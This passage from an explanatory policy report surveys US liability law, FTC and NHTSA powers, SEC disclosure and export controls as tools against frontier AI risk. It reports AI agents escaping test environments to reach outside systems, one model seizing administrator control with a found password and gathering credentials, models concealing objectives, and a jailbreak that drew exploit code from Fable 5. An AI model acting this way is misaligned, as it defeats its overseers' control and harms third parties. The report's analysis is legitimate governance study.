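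The firm must still be able to pay the award. If the accident had less than a 0.9% chance each year, the award would exceed $100 billion and the firm could not pay it in full. So in this example, warning accidents must be at least nine times as likely as catastrophes. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if warnings are rare, but sees no strong reason to expect that they will be. He may be right about loss of control, since OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But there may be no smaller accident before a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen.

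### Objections to the near-miss award

The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court threw out a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be lawful. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the $45 billion award is 90 times. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. When a catastrophe was possible but didn't happen, that rule excludes nearly everyone it would have harmed.

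Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, acknowledges that current law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that he knows of no precedent for calculating them from unrealised risks. The nearest precedent may be a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a far larger loss. But that loss would have fallen on the plaintiff, not on strangers. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

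The jury would also have to decide how likely the catastrophe was. Weil suggests that expert evaluators list the ways a model could cause one. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable, then multiply the two chances and the harm together. The sum of these results is a minimum, because the list will be incomplete. The experts would have to judge the risk as it appeared when the developer deployed the model, ignoring the accident that led to the lawsuit.

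Experts could easily disagree about the yearly chance of catastrophe by a factor of ten in either direction. If it was 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the correct award in the example would be $4.5 billion. If it was 1%, the award would be $450 billion, which the firm cannot pay. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate like this, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator and with more evidence. That is true, but any error in the jury's estimate makes the award wrong by the same factor, whereas a regulator can require a test that would be sensible at any of these probabilities.

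Nobody could sue after human extinction or a disaster that ends the rule of law. The damages Weil proposes avoid this problem because courts would award them after a near miss, before any catastrophe, though a near miss may never happen. Making several companies jointly liable would help much less, since he estimates that it would raise the largest payable sum by less than a factor of ten. Some harms also have no legal remedy. In Weil's hypothetical, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese labs learn from them, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that injures people, but no court would hold Meta liable for those injuries.

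Courts are slow, too, and they cannot announce a rule before a case reaches them. If AI capabilities rose very quickly, developers would have made their most dangerous decisions before the first appeals ended. Weil would therefore prefer legislatures to set the rules in advance, perhaps with compulsory insurance so that companies start paying for risk as soon as they deploy a model. The version of the proposal most likely to work needs a statute, so the proposal is less useful while legislatures are stalled.

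Larger awards could also discourage developers from looking for risks in their models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan warns that a company's safety research can give plaintiffs evidence that it knew of a risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Society depends heavily on these companies to discover what their models can do. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar polled 24 experts in early 2025, who rated incentives to find and disclose risks as one of the two most promising ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. A liability rule that made disclosure more expensive would weaken those incentives.

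An economic model by Chen et al. partly supports Weil. In the model, making companies pay damages that exceed the actual harm from ordinary accidents can leave society better off. But when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the ideal result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide what care a reasonable developer would have taken, which is the main question in a negligence case. It decides only whether the model caused the harm and whether the rule covers that kind of activity. Weil considers this easier for courts because judges and juries would not have to settle technical disputes about how to train a model safely.

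American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the latest version of the usual test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon, because so few organisations have the computing power, and expects the dispute to be about the size of the risk.

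Ramakrishnan doubts that courts will agree, because dangerous capabilities will become more common as other developers catch up, and because courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, including guns, rather than use them. The second reason is weaker for a developer's own tests, since a company that runs hacking agents on its own servers is more like the firm that sets off dynamite than the shop that sold it. Even so, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify, because it did little or no physical harm.

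Weil's main argument for strict liability is that negligence covers how carefully a company acts but not whether it should act at all. He says a plaintiff cannot show carelessness if no known precaution could have prevented a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan disagrees, with good support from case law. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a jury could find a developer negligent for releasing a model whose behaviour it could not control. Ramakrishnan found no developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

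The judgment-proof problem also affects the choice between strict liability and negligence. Once a catastrophe would bankrupt a firm, strict liability gives it no reason to make the catastrophe smaller, because it loses everything either way. Under negligence, a careful firm may owe nothing, so extra care can save the whole company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. He supplies the costs and probabilities below, and the two totals follow from them.

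| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if a jury would accept that as reasonable care, because it can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his numbers do not support this, because that programme costs $200 million and the firm can expect to lose at most $100 million if it takes no precautions. A jury that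 followed the Hand formula exactly would still require the comprehensive programme, because the extra $150 million it costs over the advanced one prevents $800 million of expected harm. The firm would then do best to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, so a strict standard of care can produce less safety than a lenient one when a firm is this poor.

Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would make developers withhold useful answers. Suppose a user asks a model for the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model refuse nearly everyone who asks, although most would benefit from the answer. Weil would subsidize beneficial uses while keeping developers liable for the harm. Ramakrishnan's reply is persuasive here, because a general subsidy would not remove the developer's reason to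 withhold that particular answer.

He proposes a compromise for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide. The plaintiff could go before a jury with only evidence of the model's behaviour, from which the jury could infer that the developer had been careless. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, makes a similar point about a self-driving car that runs a red light. Under the compromise, the developer could still try to prove that it had taken reasonable care, so it would keep some incentive to take care even when the possible harm exceeded its wealth.

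Insurance complicates the choice further. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case whether to impose strict liability, based on what risk remains after precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects strict liability for AI financial advisers because a market crash hurts all their clients at once and the advisers cannot prevent it. Frontier developers can do more than anyone else to reduce the risk of an escaped agent, but the largest losses would be about as hard to insure as a crash, so his test gives no clear answer on whether these developers should be strictly liable.

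Legislatures can impose strict liability without waiting for judges to extend the old doctrine. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would apply it to frontier developers whose models cause any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

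The bill would count harm from a single event or over any 12 months, so unlike the July FRONTIER text, it could cover a flaw that causes many small losses during a year. It would also void contracts that make a developer's customers pay its damages. A rich developer could pay for a $2 billion disaster, and the rule would work as intended. But if a disaster cost $1 trillion, the $100 billion firm would still gain only $50 million by halving the risk.

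### Proving causation after a misuse attack

If a criminal uses a model to kill people, victims who sue the developer must connect it to the crime. According to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, most American courts hold defendants liable for carelessly enabling a crime that they could reasonably have foreseen, but judges disagree about how foreseeable it must be. Developers have publicly discussed and tested for misuse, which makes it hard for them to call an attack unforeseeable, though it would help them if no similar attack had happened before. States may reach different answers, as they have for guns.

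A Florida case is an unusually close precedent for the theft of a model. After a man in Florida died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, his widow sued the federal government, alleging that poor security at an army laboratory had let someone take the anthrax. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2008 that a laboratory holding such material owes the public a duty to guard it with reasonable care. A developer that stores dangerous weights is in a similar position. Product liability would probably not help the victims of a stolen model, or of one that a company uses only internally, Ramakrishnan notes, because it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed.

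To win a negligence claim, victims must also link the harm to the specific thing the developer did wrong. Suppose a developer skipped a test for biological capabilities. The victims would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added a safeguard or delayed the release, and that this would have stopped the attacker. Weil thinks such links will be hard to prove because AI models are opaque, which is another reason he prefers strict liability.

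Courts have eased this burden before. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court let the trial judge infer causation because the defendant's carelessness had raised the chance of the kind of injury that followed. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient toward victims of AI attacks who have strong evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that carelessness caused the harm, but they would still have to prove that the model helped the attacker. He speculates that judges might be less lenient about that proof if they had heard no evidence of carelessness.

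If several models could have given the same help, the victims may not know which developer to sue. In 1980 California's Supreme Court faced this problem with DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who had taken it in pregnancy. The daughters could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover from the makers in proportion to market share. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because the pills were interchangeable, whereas some models would have refused the attacker's request.

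If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can run it privately and leave no chat logs, just as they could with a stolen copy. Both liability rules therefore give developers some reason to publish weights, the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a jury can at least treat that choice as careless. The model bill would make developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving published weights, or models derived from them, for five years after release, but victims would still need to prove which model the attacker had used. If they could prove this after only one attack in four, halving the risk would save the firm in the first example $12.5 million instead of $50 million.

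## Federal regulators using laws they already have

Courts can make a developer pay damages only after someone is hurt. A federal regulator can sometimes act earlier, but only under the statutes it enforces. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) deals with dangerous vehicles, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors.

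| Agency | Power before harm | Power after harm |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Demand documents and testimony; sue over a practice likely to injure consumers | Obtain an order that binds the company for years, but usually no fine for a first violation |
| NHTSA | Require a recall of vehicles with a dangerous defect, even if none has crashed | The same, plus fines for late or false reports |
| SEC | Block a public share sale until the company corrects a misleading prospectus | Seek penalties for misleading investors |

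### How the FTC investigates and what it can order

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices that closely resembles the state laws behind the attorneys general's suits. It has two main ways to make a company answer questions:

- An order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act requires a company to write a report about its business. The FTC can use these orders to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.
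- A civil investigative demand, like those that state attorneys general use, seeks documents, written answers or testimony for a possible case. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

If the evidence supports a case, the commissioners vote on a complaint, and most companies settle by accepting a consent order. The company usually promises to change its conduct, often for 20 years, without admitting wrongdoing, and sometimes an outside assessor checks that it complies.

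The consent order matters because the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first offence. It can collect civil penalties mainly from companies that break an existing order or a specific rule, such as the one on children's data. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court. But breaking an order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

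The FTC Act's definition of unfairness includes practices "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the agency can in principle sue before anyone is hurt. Its data-security cases are the best precedent for AI agents that escape their tests. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel chain Wyndham for protecting customers' data so poorly that hackers broke in three times. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable security programme, because the order didn't forbid anything specific. An order to contain AI agents "adequately" would have the same weakness.

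### The companion-chatbot inquiry

In September 2025, about two weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the companies had to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' attention, how they approve chatbot characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. A company that had done no such testing would have to tell the FTC.

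The FTC does not appear to have published any findings, but such inquiries can take years. It ordered social-media and video companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and reported on them in September 2024. Character.AI and OpenAI restricted teenagers' use of their chatbots soon after the current inquiry began, but it was only one of several pressures on them.

The inquiry had a second aim from the start. In the FTC's announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson called protecting children a priority and said the United States had to stay a "global leader" in the industry.

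### The cases it brought and the order it withdrew

Most FTC cases about AI have concerned exaggerated claims. In September 2024 the agency announced actions against five companies in Operation AI Comply. Three of the five involved familiar kinds of deception about business opportunities, according to FTC staff comments quoted by Reed Smith. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when a test had found 53%. That August it sued Air AI, alleging that the company made false promises about how much buyers could earn with its conversational software. None of these cases required the FTC to decide whether a model was dangerous. Such cases are easy to prove because the seller made a specific claim that could be checked.

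Rytr, the fifth company in the 2024 sweep, sold a writing assistant with a feature for drafting customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature produced false and deceptive reviews (Alston & Bird), and Rytr accepted a consent order. On 22 December 2025 the FTC withdrew the order, on the grounds that the alleged facts had never violated the law and that the order burdened AI innovation without helping consumers (Inside Privacy). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed the agency to review its past orders.

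Ferguson's legal objection to the Rytr case came before the Action Plan, so the White House alone does not explain the reversal. He had dissented from the case in 2024, as an ordinary commissioner under President Biden.

His objection matters a good deal for frontier risks. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) describes the decision as ruling out cases that rely mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a product. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* expects the agency to want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. The claim that someone could use a model to make a pathogen is a prediction about misuse until someone has done it. If the FTC followed its reasoning in Rytr, it would probably not sue over that risk, even though the words "likely to cause" seem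 to allow such a suit. A later commission could return to the broader reading.

The FTC can still bring deception cases, and Wiggin and Dana quotes its promise to pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities" of their AI. The agency's reasoning in Rytr concerned misuse by customers, so it also has little bearing on loss of control, such as when a developer's own agents break out of a test.

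### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two days earlier, Bolt (2026) reported in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* that FTC Chairman Ferguson believes the people who operate an AI system must answer for what it does. His view is close to California's rule against blaming an AI's autonomy, but his warning doesn't bind judges.

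On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

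Later that month, Anthropic used the prospectus for its first public share sale to disclose the demand it had received. The prospectus describes a request for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

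The request for marketing material suggests the FTC may be considering a case based on differences between what each company told customers about its safeguards and what its incident records show. An unfairness case would be harder to prove. OpenAI's agents opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models looked at one person's personal data after taking over another organisation's system, but neither fact alone shows that many consumers lost much.

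The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). An outside tester may hold results that developers never published, which would make it useful to investigators. But developers give METR access voluntarily, and they may show it less if they expect a prosecutor or regulator to obtain its files.

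On 26 October, the day the prospectus became public, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The demand is weak evidence that the company faces disproportionate scrutiny, as it had warned it would, although *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) treats it as apparent confirmation. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands, and OpenAI had received the same kind of document request.

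No complaint appears to have followed by early December 2026, and there may never be one. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about false statements by ChatGPT and a leak of users' data, and it has never announced a result.

### Recalls and permits for driverless cars

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, faces regulators who can do much more. In November 2026 several of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one before it had a fix, according to Carscoops'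 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

NHTSA can act this quickly because of powers it already has. Under a 1966 federal law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, then notify owners and repair the vehicles for free. If the manufacturer denies the defect exists, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. The defect must create an unreasonable risk of an accident, but it need not have caused one. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, although no child had been hit. The repair was a software update. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, so it doesn't need a subpoena or news reports to learn about them.

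States have the power to take driverless cars off the road. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale or issue permits to operate them. California requires a permit for driverless cars on public roads and can suspend it immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk. It suspended General Motors' subsidiary Cruise in October 2023, after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian and, according to the state, the company failed to show officials the whole video. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

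These powers have not always worked well. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars more than two years later, in December 2023. Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether it had fixed the problem. A ban can also do harm if it sends passengers back to human drivers. Waymo's analysis of 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That average is weak evidence about freeway safety, though, because Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

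No federal agency has the same powers over general-purpose models. The Food and Drug Administration can act on software that qualifies as a medical device, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act on dangerous household goods, but a general chatbot is normally neither. The Commerce Department did shut down two Anthropic models in 2026, using an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

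The Hugging Face attack shows the difference. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and the company kept testing. A rule like the one for cars would have required OpenAI to report a defect in its test environment within five working days of deciding that it existed, and then to repair it. A state with a permit system could have suspended the tests, as California suspended Cruise.

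Applying the car rules to AI models would not be straightforward. Officials would first have to decide what counts as a defect, because there is less agreement about how much a model should say about viruses than about whether a car should stay out of a closed lane. A developer can update a model that runs on its own servers, as Waymo updates its fleet, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

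### What a company must tell its investors

The SEC deals with a product's safety only when it affects the value of an investment. A company that sells shares to the public must first file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing the main risks. If the prospectus misstates a material fact, or omits one needed to avoid misleading investors, the buyers can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. Outside a public offering, shareholders who sue for fraud normally have to show intent or recklessness.

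A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, the Supreme Court said in 1988 that courts should weigh its probability against its magnitude. A 1% chance of destroying a company worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion to its shareholders, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, however much harm the company does to others, so securities law has the same main weakness as damages.

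Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Other passages that she reports are more specific:

- Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in later models.
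- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- A catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

The prospectus also describes past accidents. An error in a cybersecurity test with an outside partner let four models get out of their test environments and reach real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and gathered more credentials. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight. Almazora reports that the company had not previously disclosed these failures, though they may overlap with the intrusions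 it found after the Hugging Face attack.

No AI statute clearly required Anthropic to publish this information, but securities law gave it a strong reason to. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning that privacy failures might happen without mentioning one it had already discovered. A developer that warned only that its agents might escape, when some already had, would risk a similar suit.

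None of this required the company to be more careful. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. The SEC can stop a sale if the company describes a danger misleadingly, but not because the danger is too great. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares less than four weeks after filing.

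Disclosure law can make caution look like a problem. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It listed similar delays as a risk because they could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead. The warning is accurate, but a company less interested in safety could read it as a reason not to pause.

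Commentators disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Nolan thinks it may contain the wildest risk disclosures any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Both descriptions seem fair. An issuer's lawyers have good reason to mention every serious risk, because omitting one can lead to a lawsuit, but nothing obliges them to dwell on extinction or estimate its probability.

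Shareholders do not appear to have sued a frontier developer over statements about catastrophic risk. The nearest cases come from other industries. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. The SEC's case concerned those statements, and aviation regulators dealt with the aircraft. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders over the company's claims about its driver-assistance software but let them amend their complaint. The SEC has also punished firms for claiming to use AI when they didn't, beginning with two investment advisers that paid a combined $400,000 in 2024.

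A securities case against a frontier developer over safety would require a false or misleading statement and investors who lost money because of it. Suppose a company told investors that it halted every test that set off an alarm, and its shares fell by a fifth when records showed that it hadn't. Shareholders could sue over their losses, but people whose systems the company's AI agents had entered would have no claim under securities law.

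### Politics, staff and courts

The FTC's five-member structure was meant to keep any one president from controlling it. President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, although the FTC Act lists only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. When the agency withdrew the Rytr order, it had two members, both Republicans (Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025)). Ferguson now also helps run the president's AI task force. Presidential control can make the agency act faster when the White House is alarmed, as it was by the autumn of 2026, but it could also let the White House end an investigation.

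The FTC can also use consumer law for other purposes. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told the agency to explain when the federal ban on deception conflicts with state laws that make companies change truthful AI outputs. The FTC asked for comments on a draft in July (PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026)). Under the draft, a company that steers a model's answers to comply with laws such as Colorado's risks deceiving its users, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) attacks the draft as political control of speech. The draft probably doesn't threaten ordinary safety refusals, because openly declining to discuss pathogens doesn't deceive users. But developers could reasonably hesitate over how much to let state law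 shape their models.

The FTC is small for the work it has. Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that it had about 1,200 staff and that he aimed to reduce that to 1,100. The same staff review mergers, fight telephone scams and take some of the world's largest companies to trial. Investigating escaped agents requires people who can read attack logs and judge whether a test environment was sound, and frontier developers pay such people far more than the government does.

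Writing a general rule on AI safety would take the FTC years, because the procedures for its consumer-protection rules are unusually slow. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how Congress cut back the agency's powers after it proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978. Ambitious rules have since become riskier for every agency. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what the statute means. This change would matter a great deal if the FTC declared that "unfair" practices include training a model without an outside evaluation. It matters less when the FTC sues one company over a false advertisement, since a judge would examine the facts anyway.

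The agencies' reach also depends on whom a developer deals with. Suppose a private company trains a model that could design a pathogen, uses it only for its own research, and protects the weights badly. It has sold nothing to consumers, so the FTC would have to connect the weak security to some other product or to a public promise. NHTSA could not order a recall because no vehicle is involved. The SEC could have a case only if the company had lied to its investors about its security, since the ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales.

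## Export controls and commitments signed with the White House

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them, because of a letter from the Commerce Department. The department relied on a 2018 export law, so it did not need a new statute or a victim. The White House has mostly preferred agreements to orders. It runs a voluntary programme for testing models before release, and in September six companies signed an accord on how they would supervise their own models.

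### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, to the general public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign national access to it, including foreign employees at Anthropic's offices in the United States. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter because the department informs one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such a letter takes effect without public comment or a hearing. The department had used the same method in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence.

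CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
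- Under its own regulations, the department can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence could exploit the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick could name a risk without giving evidence for it.

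The evidence seems to have come from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed little danger, because an attacker could have used any of those models instead. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), administration officials say that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

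| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for access by any foreign national | No customers, because Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts listed organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Approved US organisations (Mythos 5) |
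| 30 June | Lutnick ends the licence requirement for both models | The public again from 1 July (Fable 5) and the approved organisations (Mythos 5) |

During those 18 days Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the department's own testers at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified an order.

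The government has not released Amazon's report or any evidence that foreign spies were trying to use the models. The list of approved organisations, in an annex to the 26 June letter, also remains undisclosed. Lutnick said in the letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. Axios could not establish exactly how the company had resolved his concerns.

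### Whether the order was legal

Mayer Brown finds the order unprecedented in several ways. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted remote use of the model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had told companies that using software over the internet without receiving the code was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Lutnick also used a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries to restrict all foreigners.

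Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). A court might disagree, because the 2018 act tells the president to set up an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies, and a challenger could argue that the department skipped a step.

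Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The court appears not to have ruled, and it may consider the case moot now that the controls are gone. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still argue that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that its decision was unreasonable.

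### What export law leaves alone

Export law covers sending technology abroad, passing it on between foreign countries or companies, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. An American developer needs no licence to train a model at home, use it internally or sell it to Americans. Because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, a strict order can still disrupt their internal work, as it did at Anthropic for two weeks, though American staff can carry on.

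The June shutdown was therefore worldwide because Anthropic had not verified each user's nationality. If it had, it could have obeyed the letter and kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a power grid. Export rules also generally exempt technology that its owner has published for anyone to download, so the department can do little about an open-weight model after release.

Loss of control is even further from the law's purpose. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to a few vetted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked it to. The next day, OpenAI's staff received the alert about the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Officials had restricted who could buy the model, but the danger came from a test on OpenAI's own computers.

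### Voluntary testing before release

The White House already had a plan for reviewing new models when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It had nearly abandoned the plan in May, when President Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony because such an order "gets in the way" of staying ahead of China. He signed a lighter version on 2 June, according to *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

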